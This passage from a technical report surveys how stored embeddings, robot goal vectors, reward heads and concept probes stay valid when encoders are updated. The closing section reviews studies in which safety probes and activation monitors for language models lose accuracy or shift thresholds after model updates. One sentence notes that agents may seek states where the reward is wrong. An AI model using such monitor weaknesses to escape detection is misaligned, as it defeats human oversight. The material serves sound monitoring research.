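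|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder's | 22.57% | 39.00% | 36.10% |
| Second encoder's | – | 56.07% | 66.09% |

The third encoder passes the cross-test on the first gallery, so compatibility can carry over from one update to the next. Although it is a better encoder than the second, it does worse on that gallery. The update gain, relative to what a complete backfill would achieve, falls from 45% for the second encoder to 25% for the third. (Shen and colleagues report 37% for the third because their table keeps the second encoder's upper bound.) The first encoder was also weak, which made the test easy to pass.

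*CoReS* (2021), a paper on fixed classifiers, points out that training each encoder against its predecessor supports compatibility between distant versions only indirectly, through the versions in between.

In *CL2R*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2022) studied longer chains of updates, which they called compatible lifelong learning. The encoder learns new classes in batches, and each version starts from the previous version's weights. Training can use only a few stored images of each earlier class, so the network tends to forget what it learned before. The gallery is never re-encoded. The main measure is the share of all version pairs that pass the cross-test.

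Biondi and colleagues (2026) split the same 100 classes of small photos into different numbers of batches. Each column of the table gives the share of pairs that passed.

| Training | 2 versions | 7 versions | 16 versions | 31 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with some old images | 100% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| The same, with the influence loss | 100% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| Forward maps, composed (FAN) | 100% | 14% | 15% | 7% |
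| Fixed classifier with distillation | 100% | 38% | 45% | 34% |
| Fixed classifier with contrastive loss | 100% | 86% | 90% | 49% |

Every method passes after a single update, as the first column shows, but the methods differ in the last column. The pattern was similar for two other image collections. With 31 versions, the fixed classifier with the contrastive loss passed on 77% of pairs in one and 60% in the other, while no method without a fixed classifier passed on more than 14% in any of the three collections.

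Forgetting explains only part of the decline. In the 2022 experiments on ten versions, the influence loss passed the compatibility test on 7% of pairs of versions, and the fixed classifier passed on 44%. When Biondi and colleagues prevented forgetting by retraining every version from scratch on all the data so far, the pass rates rose to 38% and 60%.

A pass rate can also exaggerate a failure. When each update adds only a few classes, neighbouring encoders are nearly equally accurate, and a tiny difference decides whether a pair passes. In the ten-version experiment, the fixed classifier failed on more than half the pairs, but on the older galleries the last encoder was on average only 0.3 points less accurate than the encoders that had made them. For FAN, which converts stored vectors with one learned map per update, the same shortfall was 1 point with three versions, 5.5 with five and 16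 with ten. An owner should record the size of the shortfall as well as whether each pair passes.

### Models trained on embeddings

Many companies use stored embeddings as inputs to other models. *Learning Backward Compatible Embeddings* (Hu, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting where an embedding team trains an encoder for one purpose, such as recommending products, and consumer teams train their own models on its output for other purposes, such as detecting fraud. An agent's reward head corresponds to a consumer team's model.

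The safest way to keep consumer models working after an update is to keep every encoder running and store every version's embeddings. Each consumer model then continues to receive embeddings from the version it was trained on. Hu and colleagues use this as their upper bound but consider it too expensive for services with billions of embeddings. The consumer teams could instead retrain their models, but moving them all to a new version can take years.

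Their method, BC-Aligner, keeps only the latest encoder and one small matrix per update. Call an input's embedding under version k z_k. While training encoder k, the team also trains a matrix W_k, the backward map to the previous version. The basic form of the loss is

(encoder k's ordinary loss) + λ · (average of ‖W_k z_k − z_{k−1}‖²)

The encoder and the matrix learn together, so the encoder can settle into a space from which a matrix can recover the old embeddings. The team can then discard encoder k−1. If a consumer model needs version 0, the team composes the maps:

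W₁W₂ ⋯ W_k z_k ≈ z₀

The product of the matrices can be computed in advance, so the conversion takes one matrix multiplication however many updates there have been.

Each map makes some error, δ_k = W_k z_k − z_{k−1}. After two updates the total error is

W₁W₂z₂ − z₀ = W₁(z₁ + δ₂) − z₀ = δ₁ + W₁δ₂

and after k updates it is

δ₁ + W₁δ₂ + W₁W₂δ₃ + … + W₁ ⋯ W_{k−1}δ_k

Every later error passes through the old matrices, which can enlarge it. If each matrix stretches a certain direction by 10%, an error in that direction at the tenth update is 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.4 times as large by the time it reaches version 0. Rotations preserve length, so they can't enlarge errors.

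BC-Aligner therefore penalises each new error as it will appear in every earlier space. At the third update, for example, it replaces ‖δ₃‖² with

(‖δ₃‖² + ‖W₂δ₃‖² + ‖W₁W₂δ₃‖²) / 3

This requires no old encoders beyond the previous one, only the stored matrices.

### The recommender experiment

Hu and colleagues tested BC-Aligner on Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and groceries. They trained five encoder versions to predict which products a user would review next. The training data grew from the first 50% of reviews to the first 90%, and the networks also became larger over time.

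Five kinds of consumer model used the version 0 embeddings and were never retrained. They predicted:

- whether a user would soon review anything
- whether a user would soon give a good rating
- whether a product's average rating would exceed a threshold
- whether a product's ratings would vary widely
- whether a particular user would rate a particular product well

The encoders were not trained on these tasks and had no access to the ratings. The table shows the average performance loss relative to keeping every encoder, for instruments, games and groceries in that order.

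| Method | Loss on recommendation (%) | Loss on the five other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First encoder only | 26.81 / 25.55 / 27.79 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| First encoder, fine-tuned on new data | 7.69 / 10.61 / 24.74 | 7.46 / 6.72 / 5.52 |
| New encoders, no map | 0 / 0 / 0 | 26.45 / 30.81 / 22.07 |
| New encoders, maps fitted afterwards | 0 / 0 / 0 | 10.25 / 8.25 / 6.36 |
| New encoders trained to match the previous embeddings directly | 9.00 / 9.12 / 11.31 | 0.80 / 0.62 / 0.33 |
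| Encoder and map trained together, basic loss | 3.67 / 3.98 / 2.90 | 1.07 / 1.03 / 2.17 |
| BC-Aligner | 2.96 / 3.35 / 3.21 | 0.65 / 0.59 / 0.07 |

The consumer models scored between 66 and 73 on average when every encoder was kept, on a scale where guessing scores 50. Their scores fell close to 50 when they used the new embeddings without a map. With BC-Aligner, they lost less than 1% of their score, and the encoder lost about 3% on recommendation.

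Hu and colleagues' plots of results over time for musical instruments support their account of error growth. After the first update, all the jointly trained methods had similar errors. The error in recovering version 0 then rose sharply under the basic loss and more slowly under BC-Aligner. BC-Aligner's loss on each of the five consumer tasks stayed fairly stable over the four updates.

The new loss helped only with joint training. When Hu and colleagues used it to fit maps to finished encoders, the performance drop on the consumer tasks grew from 6–10% to 14–16%. A map alone may have too little freedom to keep the error small in several spaces at once.

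Vejendla objects that joint training ties model development to deployment and may hold the new encoder back. In Hu and colleagues' results, joint training lowered recommendation performance by about 3%, while fitting the maps afterwards lowered the consumer models' performance by 6–10%. A team with important consumer models that it can't retrain has good reason to accept the 3% loss.

Backward maps are also in commercial use. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a linear map from each version to the one before it, and reports that consumer models did as well with the mapped embeddings in offline and live tests. Without such maps, moving consumer models to a new version often took months or quarters. The reported result is for mapping back one version, not for chaining maps across many versions.

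### Ten small errors

The household robot, whose stored goal is (1, 0), shows how small errors add up. Its engineers have updated the encoder ten times. After each update they fit a rotation back to the previous version, and each rotation is off by 3 degrees. A single error is hard to notice, since the cosine similarity between the right vector and the mapped one is cos 3° ≈ 0.999.

If all the errors turn the same way, they add up to 3n degrees after n updates. If each is equally likely to turn either way, they partly cancel, and the typical total (the root mean square) is 3√n degrees.

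| Updates | Systematic error | Similarity to the goal | Typical random error | Similarity to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3° | 0.999 | 3° | 0.999 |
| 5 | 15° | 0.966 | 6.7° | 0.993 |
| 10 | 30° | 0.866 | 9.5° | 0.986 |

If the robot counts its goal as reached when the similarity is at least 0.95, it allows an error of about 18 degrees. With systematic errors, it stops recognising the cup on the shelf at the seventh update. With random errors, only about 2% of chains are outside the limit after ten updates. If systematic errors turn the embedding of the cup on the floor towards the stored goal, that embedding becomes the better match at the sixteenth update, although no single update would have looked suspicious.

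Hu and colleagues use the same square-root rule to explain why their errors grew slowly. The rule assumes that the errors are independent and average zero. Successive updates can violate this assumption because they often share a training procedure, and any bias in that procedure recurs with each update.

*Cross-Day Compatibility of Daily Item Embeddings* (Wang, 2026) describes a case from online advertising in which a company retrained its product embeddings every day. Starting each day's training from the previous day's state kept the embeddings' directions stable, but the vectors kept getting longer. They were on average 42% longer than independently trained embeddings on the first day and 103% longer on the eighth. From one day to the next, a product's embedding moved 80% less than with independent training, but over seven days it moved only 4% less. A test on consecutive days would therefore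 have missed most of the problem, and so would cosine similarity, which ignores length.

Rescaling the whole model daily kept the vectors within about 8% of the independently trained ones. It also gave the best click predictions of the 32 setups Wang compared, though its lead over the version without rescaling was within the margin of error. A consumer model that uses the raw numbers can be affected by a vector's length as well as its direction, so the model's owner should track both.

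### Subtracting the drift

A text encoder that keeps learning from new collections can lose its match with documents it embedded earlier. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, correct for this with a very simple backward map, the subtraction of one vector. After each update they take the training queries q of the current collection, embed them with the old and the new encoder, and average the difference:

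Δ_t = average of [new(q) − old(q)]

To search documents from several versions ago, the system adds up the Δ vectors for all the updates since then and subtracts the sum from the new query embedding. It needs no data from the earlier collections.

Goswami and colleagues fine-tuned one encoder on five collections in turn. They embedded each collection's documents only once, right after fine-tuning on that collection. The table shows the ranking score (nDCG, out of 100) on the first collection, a set of web passages, after each round of training.

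| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 40.2 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| With drift compensation | 40.2 | 39.9 | 38.5 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
| With compensation and distillation | 40.2 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 39.0 | 39.3 |

Distillation here adds a training term that keeps each new embedding close to the previous encoder's embedding of the same text. On the third collection, HotpotQA, fine-tuning alone lowered the score from 71.5 to 59.1 in two rounds. With compensation, it fell only to 67.5. At the end, the average score over all five collections was 49.4 without compensation, 53.5 with it, and 54.1 with compensation and distillation.

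Re-encoding all the documents with the final encoder gave only 50.1, although such a full backfill normally serves as the upper bound. The final encoder had partly forgotten the earlier collections, so its new embeddings of their documents were worse than the stored ones. Document embeddings had also drifted more than query embeddings, so the two matched poorly. If an encoder has specialised since the gallery was made, it is worth testing a re-encoded sample before replacing the stored embeddings.

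Drift compensation mostly limits a loss rather than improving scores. On the first three collections, the final encoder with compensation still scored below the encoder that had embedded the documents, so it fails the cross-test. The main experiments also assume that the system knows which collection each query is meant for. In that case, the owner could keep all five encoders and use the matching one. The encoders' scores right after each round of plain fine-tuning average 54.7, slightly better than either form of compensation, and at four bytes per parameter all five would fit in about 2.7 gigabytes.

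The method relies on most queries moving in a similar direction, which is plausible when each encoder starts from the last one's weights. This means the method can't undo a rotation. In the cup example, the shelf's embedding moves by (−1, 1) and the floor's by (1, −1), so the average drift is (0, 0) and subtracting it changes nothing. The robot still prefers the cup on the floor.

### Chaining or anchoring

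Engineers can map every new encoder version directly to the first one instead of to the previous one. With this method, called anchoring in this report, errors in the intermediate maps no longer matter.

A simple argument supports anchoring when the maps are linear. A chain of linear maps is a linear map, and a chain of rotations is a rotation. The best direct map therefore has squared error no higher than that of any chain of the same kind on the samples used to fit the direct map. A chain can still be more accurate on new data if there are too few samples to fit a direct map reliably.

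*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (Yang and Feng, 2026) compared the two on new data. TESSERA turns a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of land into 128 numbers, and has three releases: 1, 1.1 and 2. Yang and Feng trained a land-cover classifier on release 2 and gave it converted embeddings from release 1. The converters were small networks, fitted on 15 sites and tested on five others.

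| Input to the release 2 classifier | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Release 2 itself | – | 93.7% |
| Release 1, converted directly | 0.058 | 92.3% |
| Release 1, converted through 1.1 | 0.087 | 89.9% |

With linear converters, the direct route also had a lower error than the chain (0.061 versus 0.082). The chain may have done worse because the second converter amplified the first one's errors, or because release 1.1 lacked information that release 2 needs. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but converting directly avoids both problems.

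Maystre and colleagues used Procrustes, the best-rotation method described earlier, to align each monthly retraining of a film recommender with a fixed reference version. For finding similar films, this beat warm starts, BC-Aligner and an unrestricted linear map. For predicting genres with classifiers trained on the reference version, the rotation again beat the linear map, but methods that changed the encoder's training did better. They even beat retraining the classifiers on the new embeddings, so the compatibility constraint seems to have improved the embeddings.

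Maystre and colleagues also proved a bound on the error of an anchored rotation. If the typical difference between corresponding dot products in the two versions (the root mean square over all pairs of items) is at most δ, and embeddings have D dimensions, then after the best rotation

average squared distance ≤ √(2D) · δ

The bound depends on how far the two versions differ, not on how many versions came between them. For unit-length embeddings with D = 128 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.16, which guarantees an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92. With 768 dimensions, the guaranteed average falls to about 0.80. Individual vectors can have a lower similarity than the guaranteed average.

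Anchoring requires paired samples from the first and the latest version. Hu and colleagues chain their maps because they assume that the old encoders and embeddings are gone. But the fixed set of source records described earlier can provide paired samples for any two versions. For 20,000 items and 768-number embeddings, storing the set's embeddings takes about 61 megabytes per version, plus space for the records. If different consumer models depend on different versions, the owner needs a direct map from the latest version to each of those versions. Over ten updates, that means up to 55 fits instead of ten, though each fit is quick.

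The reference set can become outdated. A recommender's first version has no embeddings for products launched later, and a robot's early observations may not include its new kitchen. If the old encoder still runs, the owner can add new items to the set. If it doesn't, a chain may be the only way to cover them.

Anchoring each encoder's training is riskier than anchoring a map, because it can make every later encoder reproduce the first one's weaknesses. Biondi and colleagues' fixed classifier doesn't have this problem. *Orthogonal Low Rank Embedding Stabilization* (2025) applies an orthogonal transformation after each retraining of a recommender, without changing the training itself, so that each dimension keeps a consistent meaning for the models that use the embeddings.

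Whichever route the engineers take, they need to test the converted embeddings on the consumer model itself. Hu and colleagues found that alignment error tracked the losses on their consumer tasks and proposed it as a general substitute for those losses. Yang and Feng found a counterexample when they converted release 1.1 to release 2 at a new group of sites, where the converter with the higher similarity was worse for their land-cover classifier. A converter fitted on the original sites produced embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the true ones, and the classifier was 59.7% accurate on them. A converter fitted on other sites in the new group had a similarity of 0.88, but the classifier's accuracy was 78.4%. The test covered only four sites, and one type of land made up two thirds of the points, so the size of the accuracy gap is uncertain.

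## Moving a stored goal or reward to a new encoder

Moving a household robot's goals to a new encoder is usually much easier than moving a photo gallery, because a robot with a dozen stored goals can re-encode them all in seconds. The move is harder when an objective has no source record, as with a trained reward head, or when a planner scores situations no camera has recorded. The options therefore depend on how the developers stored the objective.

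### Four forms of stored objective

The robot's (1, 0) is a goal embedding. The simplest reward for it is minus the distance from the current observation to the goal:

r(o) = −‖E(o) − z_goal‖

Here E is the encoder, o is the observation and z_goal is the stored vector.

Many robot planners use a distance like this as a cost to minimise. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls a robot from a picture of the finished task. It combines a video encoder with a predictor, a network that takes an embedding and an action and outputs the embedding that should come next. Together they form a world model. The planner works as follows:

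1. The encoder embeds the current camera image and the goal image.
2. The planner proposes many action sequences, and the predictor computes the embedding that each would lead to.
3. The planner scores each predicted embedding ẑ by its L1 distance to the goal, Σᵢ |ẑᵢ − z_goal,ᵢ|, and searches further around the best sequences.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the winning sequence and plans again.

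DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, two planners of the same kind, use the squared Euclidean distance instead, according to *Reperesentation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026). A goal embedding can be large. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the encoder describes each image with 256 vectors, one per patch, each containing 1,280 numbers. The basic cost is the average squared difference over all 327,680 entries.

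Designers can also write the goal as a sentence. With a model such as CLIP, the reward can be the similarity between the camera image and a sentence like "the cup is on the shelf":

r(o) = cos(image(o), text(sentence))

A reward head f computes the reward from the embedding, r(o) = f(E(o)). Agents of the Dreamer family, which learn largely from imagined experience, train such a head on their world model's latent state, the vector that summarises what the agent has observed so far. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a similar head to train language models. If h_x and h_y are the embeddings of a prompt and a response, a two-layer network computes

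Φ(x, y) = MLP(h_x, h_y, h_y − h_x)

and training adds 0.3 Φ to the ordinary reward.

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that separates inputs with some property from inputs without it. A common recipe, which *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) also uses, subtracts one average from another:

v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

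where h is an activation, the vector that one layer of the model computes for an input. Developers can detect the concept with a linear probe, which computes a score w · h + b and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold T. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations. If they use the probe's score as a reward or penalty in training, the direction becomes a stored objective.

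### The options for each form

| Option | Goal embedding | Sentence | Reward head | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old encoder for the reward | Run both encoders on each observation | Run the old image–text model beside the new encoder | Run the old encoder and pass its output to the head | Run the old language model on the same text |
| Re-encode | Encode the goal image again | Encode the sentence again | Impossible, because the head is a set of weights | Average new activations over the stored examples |
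| Fit a map | Map the goal forward or the observations backward | Map new image embeddings to the old space | Put a backward map in front of the head | Combine a backward map with the probe |
| Train for compatibility | Tie the new encoder to old embeddings of the goal scenes | Tie it to old embeddings of images and captions | Penalise changes in the head's output | Penalise changes in the probe's score |
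| Retrain the part that reads the embedding | Nothing to retrain | Nothing to retrain | Fit a new head to labelled observations | Fit a new probe to labelled examples |

Re-encoding is the first choice for goal images and sentences, since it takes only one run of the new encoder per goal. The V-JEPA 2-AC planner already encodes its goal image when it plans, so developers who keep the image have no vector to convert. They still need a new predictor, because the old one learned to predict the old encoder's embeddings. They also need to reset any threshold on distance or similarity, since the scale may differ between the two encoders.

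Re-encoding fails when the goal never came from an observation. The exploration method HESS, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, creates such goals on purpose. It takes the embedding g of a state the agent has visited and pushes it farther from the agent's current embedding z:

g_new = g + d · (g − z) / ‖g − z‖

With d = 5, the result can lie beyond anything the agent has seen, which makes it useful for exploration. No image corresponds to it, so after an encoder update the developers would have to map it to the new embedding space or rebuild it from the two original states. To rebuild a goal they made by averaging several embeddings, they need all the original images.

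Several 2026 planning methods replace the plain distance to the goal vector with a learned cost, because two images can be close in embedding space even when the robot needs many steps to get from one to the other. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) learns a cost intended to reflect progress towards the goal, keeping the encoder and predictor fixed during training. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns a function that is low when an imagined state is compatible with reaching the goal. Such a cost is effectively a reward head with two inputs, so re-encoding the goal image updates the goal vector but not the learned cost, which also depends on the encoder.

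A reward head has no source record, but the observations and labels used to train it serve the same purpose. If the labels are lost but the old encoder still runs, developers can use it with the old head to compute rewards for stored observations, then train a new head for the new encoder to reproduce those rewards. The new head also learns the old head's mistakes, and this training gives it little guidance for situations missing from the stored observations.

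With a linear probe, a map adds no work at run time. If the backward map is Ah + t, the old probe applied to a mapped activation gives

w · (Ah + t) + b = (Aᵀw) · h + (w · t + b)

The developers can therefore compute a new weight vector Aᵀw and a new offset once, and discard the map. This works for any affine map, including ones that stretch the space. If the agent instead measures its distance to a goal, the developers can move the goal only when the map is a rotation. Otherwise, they have to map every observation.

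Even if the new space is just a rotation of the old one, rotating the stored goal doesn't preserve V-JEPA 2-AC's planning costs, because L1 distance depends on the axes. Suppose one predicted state differs from the goal by (3, 0) and another by (2, 2). Their L1 distances are 3 and 4, so the planner selects the first. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the differences are about (2.1, 2.1) and (0, 2.8), with L1 distances of 4.2 and 2.8, so it selects the second. To reproduce the old costs, the developers would have to map every predicted state back to the old space.

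Fitting a single rotation to all 327,680 entries in the patch vectors would require far more paired samples than anyone is likely to have. Engineers would instead fit one map for 1,280-number vectors and apply it to each patch, which requires both encoders to cut the image into the same patches.

### States that no camera has recorded

Suppose the robot's developers keep the old encoder only to compute the reward. It can score the image the camera has just taken. But a planner has to compare possible futures, and the predictor outputs these as embeddings in the new encoder's space. The old encoder accepts only images, so it can't score these embeddings.

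*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, identifies the lack of readable images as a drawback of this design. But the design makes planning faster: according to the survey, V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds per action, while planning with generated images takes about four minutes under comparable conditions.

Re-encoding the goal image avoids the problem, because the goal and the imagined states are then in the same space. If the goal has no image, or the objective is a reward head, the developers have several other options:

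- They can map each imagined embedding back to the old space and score it there.
- They can train a decoder that turns imagined embeddings into images, then run the old encoder on those. This gives up much of the speed, and the reward then depends on details that the decoder may have invented.
- They can keep the old predictor as well as the old encoder, and let the old world model imagine the same action sequences. This preserves the objective, but the old predictor then determines which plan looks best, so a more accurate new predictor brings little benefit.
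- They can train a new head on the new encoder's embeddings of real observations, using the old system's rewards as labels, and apply it to imagined states.

A map or head fitted only on real observations may be unreliable on imagined states, because prediction errors grow with the length of the plan and imagined embeddings can drift away from anything the encoder would produce. If the developers have recordings of the robot at work, they can include this drift in the fit. They start the new world model from a recorded frame, feed it the actions the robot took, and pair the imagined embedding with the old encoder's embedding of the frame that followed. A map fitted on such pairs learns to correct typical prediction errors as well as the change of encoder.

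### A frozen encoder for the reward

Keeping the old encoder guarantees that every real observation gets exactly the same reward as before. Chu's experiment gives some idea of how much this matters when the rest of the system keeps changing.

During reinforcement learning, a language model's weights change at every step. Taking the reward head's inputs h_x and h_y from the model in training would therefore mean updating the encoder thousands of times under a fixed head. Chu instead took them from a frozen copy of the original model and compared the two arrangements. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the head's output was 0.002 with the frozen encoder and 0.087 with the changing one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges pairs of answers, the finished model won 90.8% of comparisons with the frozen encoder, 87.1% with the changing encoder and 84.3% without the extra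 reward, so the changing encoder lost more than half of the benefit.

The difference in variance follows partly from the design, because a frozen encoder always gives the same text the same embedding. The win rates are better evidence, but they come from one ablation on one model. The comparison also doesn't show whether a fitted map or a periodically refitted head would have done as well as freezing the encoder.

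The frozen encoder added no overhead in this case because standard training of this kind already keeps a copy of the original model in memory to limit how far the new one departs from it. But a robot would need to run a second encoder on every observation, and this would still not solve its planner's problem with imagined states.

### Joining an encoder to another agent's controller

Few experiments connect a new encoder to something an agent has already learned. The closest ones join one agent's encoder to another agent's controller, the part of the network that turns embeddings into actions. A controller, like a reward head, is trained on one encoder's output.

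Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) describe a method called SAPS in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*. They trained agents separately on versions of two simple video games with different backgrounds, camera distances or physics. To get paired samples, they recoloured the images or replayed the same actions from the same random seed in both versions of a game. They then used singular value decomposition to fit an affine map from one encoder's space to the other's, and ran the combined agent without further training.

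The table gives the range of average scores for SAPS, for R3L (an earlier method based on relative representations), and for joining the parts directly.

| Encoder and controller | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, nine pairings of three background colours | −4 to 175 | 776 to 810 | 786 to 859 |
| CarRacing, encoder for a distant camera, standard controllers | 2 to 152 | 527 to 605 | 712 to 727 |
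| CarRacing, three backgrounds, controller for a slow car | 83 to 148 | 268 to 564 | 746 to 824 |
| LunarLander, two backgrounds, same gravity | −444 to −390 | – | 8 to 52 |
| LunarLander, controller for weaker gravity | −276 to −271 | – | −242 to −204 |

In CarRacing, the mapped agents drove about as well as agents trained as a whole. Parts from separate training runs could be incompatible even when both runs used the same background. When these parts were joined directly, the agents averaged 175, 43 and 11 for the three colours.

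The results were much weaker in LunarLander. Agents trained as a whole score about 221 on a white background and 192 on a red one. The map recovered only a small part of that performance, although it avoided the worst crashes. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that a slight misalignment is enough to send a landing off course, and they note that some combinations did very badly and lowered the average.

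This failure was not visible in the similarity scores. In both games, the mean cosine similarity between matched frames was 0.23 to 0.30 without a map and 0.92 to 0.99 with alignment. An error that doesn't affect driving on a wide track can still cause a landing to fail. A reward that only has to distinguish a shelf from a floor should tolerate a similar error, but one that has to distinguish a cup safely on the shelf from a cup at its edge may not.

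A normal encoder update is easier than these tests in two ways. Both encoders can process the same image, so nobody has to find matching situations in two different games. An error in scoring one observation also doesn't by itself change the next one, whereas a controller's error affects the next observation and then the next action. But the agent chooses actions to get a high reward, which can lead it to states where the score is wrong.

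*R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) requires more preparation, because each controller learns from the start to act on an observation's similarities to a set of anchor observations. The anchors' embeddings change as the encoder trains, so the method blends old and new values to keep the controller's inputs from shifting too abruptly. A later encoder can then work with the controller if it has embedded corresponding anchors.

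SAPS can make a controller or reward head already trained on ordinary embeddings work with a new encoder, but R3L can't. SAPS also scored higher in most of the CarRacing combinations, though R3L did better in several, such as a green background with a controller that could not idle (824 against 781). R3L's extra constraint can also make training harder, and attempts to train LunarLander agents with R3L failed. Relative representations may still appeal to developers who are designing a reward head now, provided they first check that the head learns as well from them as from ordinary embeddings.

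### Holding goals in place while the encoder learns

Some agents learn their encoder and their behaviour at the same time, so their goals have to stay valid through many small encoder updates. In HESS, for example, a high-level policy chooses a subgoal embedding every 50 steps, and a low-level policy receives the negative distance to that subgoal as its reward. If the encoder changes, the same embedding refers to a different place.

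Li and colleagues show this in a simulated maze where a robot has to leave a corridor. After 250,000 training steps without any stabilisation, the correct subgoal for the high-level policy to choose at the start of the maze was above the robot's position in embedding space. After 650,000 steps, it was to the right, even though the robot and the maze had not changed.

HESS adds a penalty that ties each state's new embedding to the one it had just before the update:

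average of λ(s) · ‖new(s) − old(s)‖

The weight λ(s) is positive for the 30% of states that already fit the encoder's training objective best and zero for the others. With the penalty, embeddings near the start of the maze hardly moved after 250,000 steps. Removing the penalty slowed or reduced learning, mostly in tasks where the robot used images rather than simple numerical inputs.

The penalty closely resembles the L2 penalty that failed in face search. Several differences could explain why it helps here:

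- HESS continues to train the same encoder. The penalty is zero at the start of each update and only has to limit movement, while a separately trained face encoder first has to find the old embeddings.
- It leaves 70% of the states free, including those that the encoder still places badly. The face encoder had to match the old embedding of every image.
- A HESS subgoal guides the robot for 50 steps, whereas a face gallery has to stay valid until somebody replaces it.
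- The subgoal space has few dimensions, and the robot only needs a rough direction of travel. The face test required the right person to pass a strict threshold.

No experiment has tested these explanations against each other, but they suggest that the face result is not a good reason for developers who fine-tune an existing encoder to rule out a direct penalty.

HESS protects each embedding only against the latest update. The reference moves with the encoder, so small permitted changes can add up, as errors do in a chain of maps. The penalty also seems to work less well in noisy environments. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added random noise to the robot's position and found that HESS's embeddings kept shifting, often leaving subgoals that the robot could not reach. The paper's method, HLPS, learns a probability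 distribution over possible embeddings and was more stable. The paper also transferred the subgoal encoder and the low-level policy together to a new task, which avoids a mismatch between them. The agent learned faster than one that started from scratch.

An alternative is to let the embeddings move and hold the output of the network that uses them steady. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, do this for a policy. Their method trains a teacher that has privileged information and a student that sees less, with one policy for both. In each round, it first updates the encoders while the policy stays frozen, then updates the policy while the encoders stay frozen. During the encoder phase, it adds the loss

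−average of cos(policy(old(o)), policy(new(o)))

which is lowest when the policy gives the same output before and after the update. Like the influence loss, it passes new embeddings through a frozen network, but it compares the result with the old output instead of the correct class.

Without this term, the teacher's success rate in one navigation task fell from 100% to 55%, and the student's from 100% to 53%. In a simulated running task, the student's score fell from 2,510 to 2,343. Two other tasks showed little change. Because RAIL retrains the policy after every encoder phase, these results don't show whether a policy that never changes would keep working.

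The same idea could keep a reward head f valid, with a loss such as the average of (f(new(o)) − f(old(o)))². For the robot whose head returns the first coordinate, the swapped encoder would change the reward for a cup on the shelf from 1 to 0, and the loss would penalise that change. The encoder could still change the second coordinate freely, which leaves it more room to improve than a penalty on the whole embedding would. But the loss only penalises reward changes on observations in the training data.

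No experiment seems to have trained a new encoder with the influence loss or one of its successors, left an agent's goal embeddings or reward head unchanged, and then checked what the agent does. HESS and RAIL come closest, but both update the agent's behaviour along with its encoder.

### Concept directions in updated language models

Language models offer more evidence, because developers release new versions often and researchers can test an old probe on each. A base model usually has an instruction-tuned successor, trained further to follow requests, and sometimes a distilled one, trained on a stronger model's answers.

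Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompts used for training and testing, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set.

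A probe can still work after such a rotation because it measures only one direction, w, and movement at right angles to w doesn't change its score. If rotation were the only effect, a turn of θ would preserve a fraction cos θ of the distance between the classes along the probe's direction. That predicts 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. However, the probes were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful, since they flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to sound that way.

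In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested four kinds of probe at six layers of two models after 12 updates, and found many more failures. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Drops this large occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts.

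These two results are compatible. Duan's most stable probes and Tsatsos's probes both used prompts from XSTest. Tsatsos also chose the layer that separated the training prompts best, while Duan's averages include layers where a probe may have been fragile from the start. So whether a direction survives depends on the concept and the layer, and a good result for harmful requests doesn't guarantee one for another concept.

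In most of the failed cases that Duan examined, the model still represented the concept. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. A map fitted on unlabelled pairs of old and new activations repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard for a repair was lenient, because it counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70.

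AUC measures only the order of the scores, but an objective with a threshold also depends on their values. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later public version. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking it alone would not have revealed these shifts.

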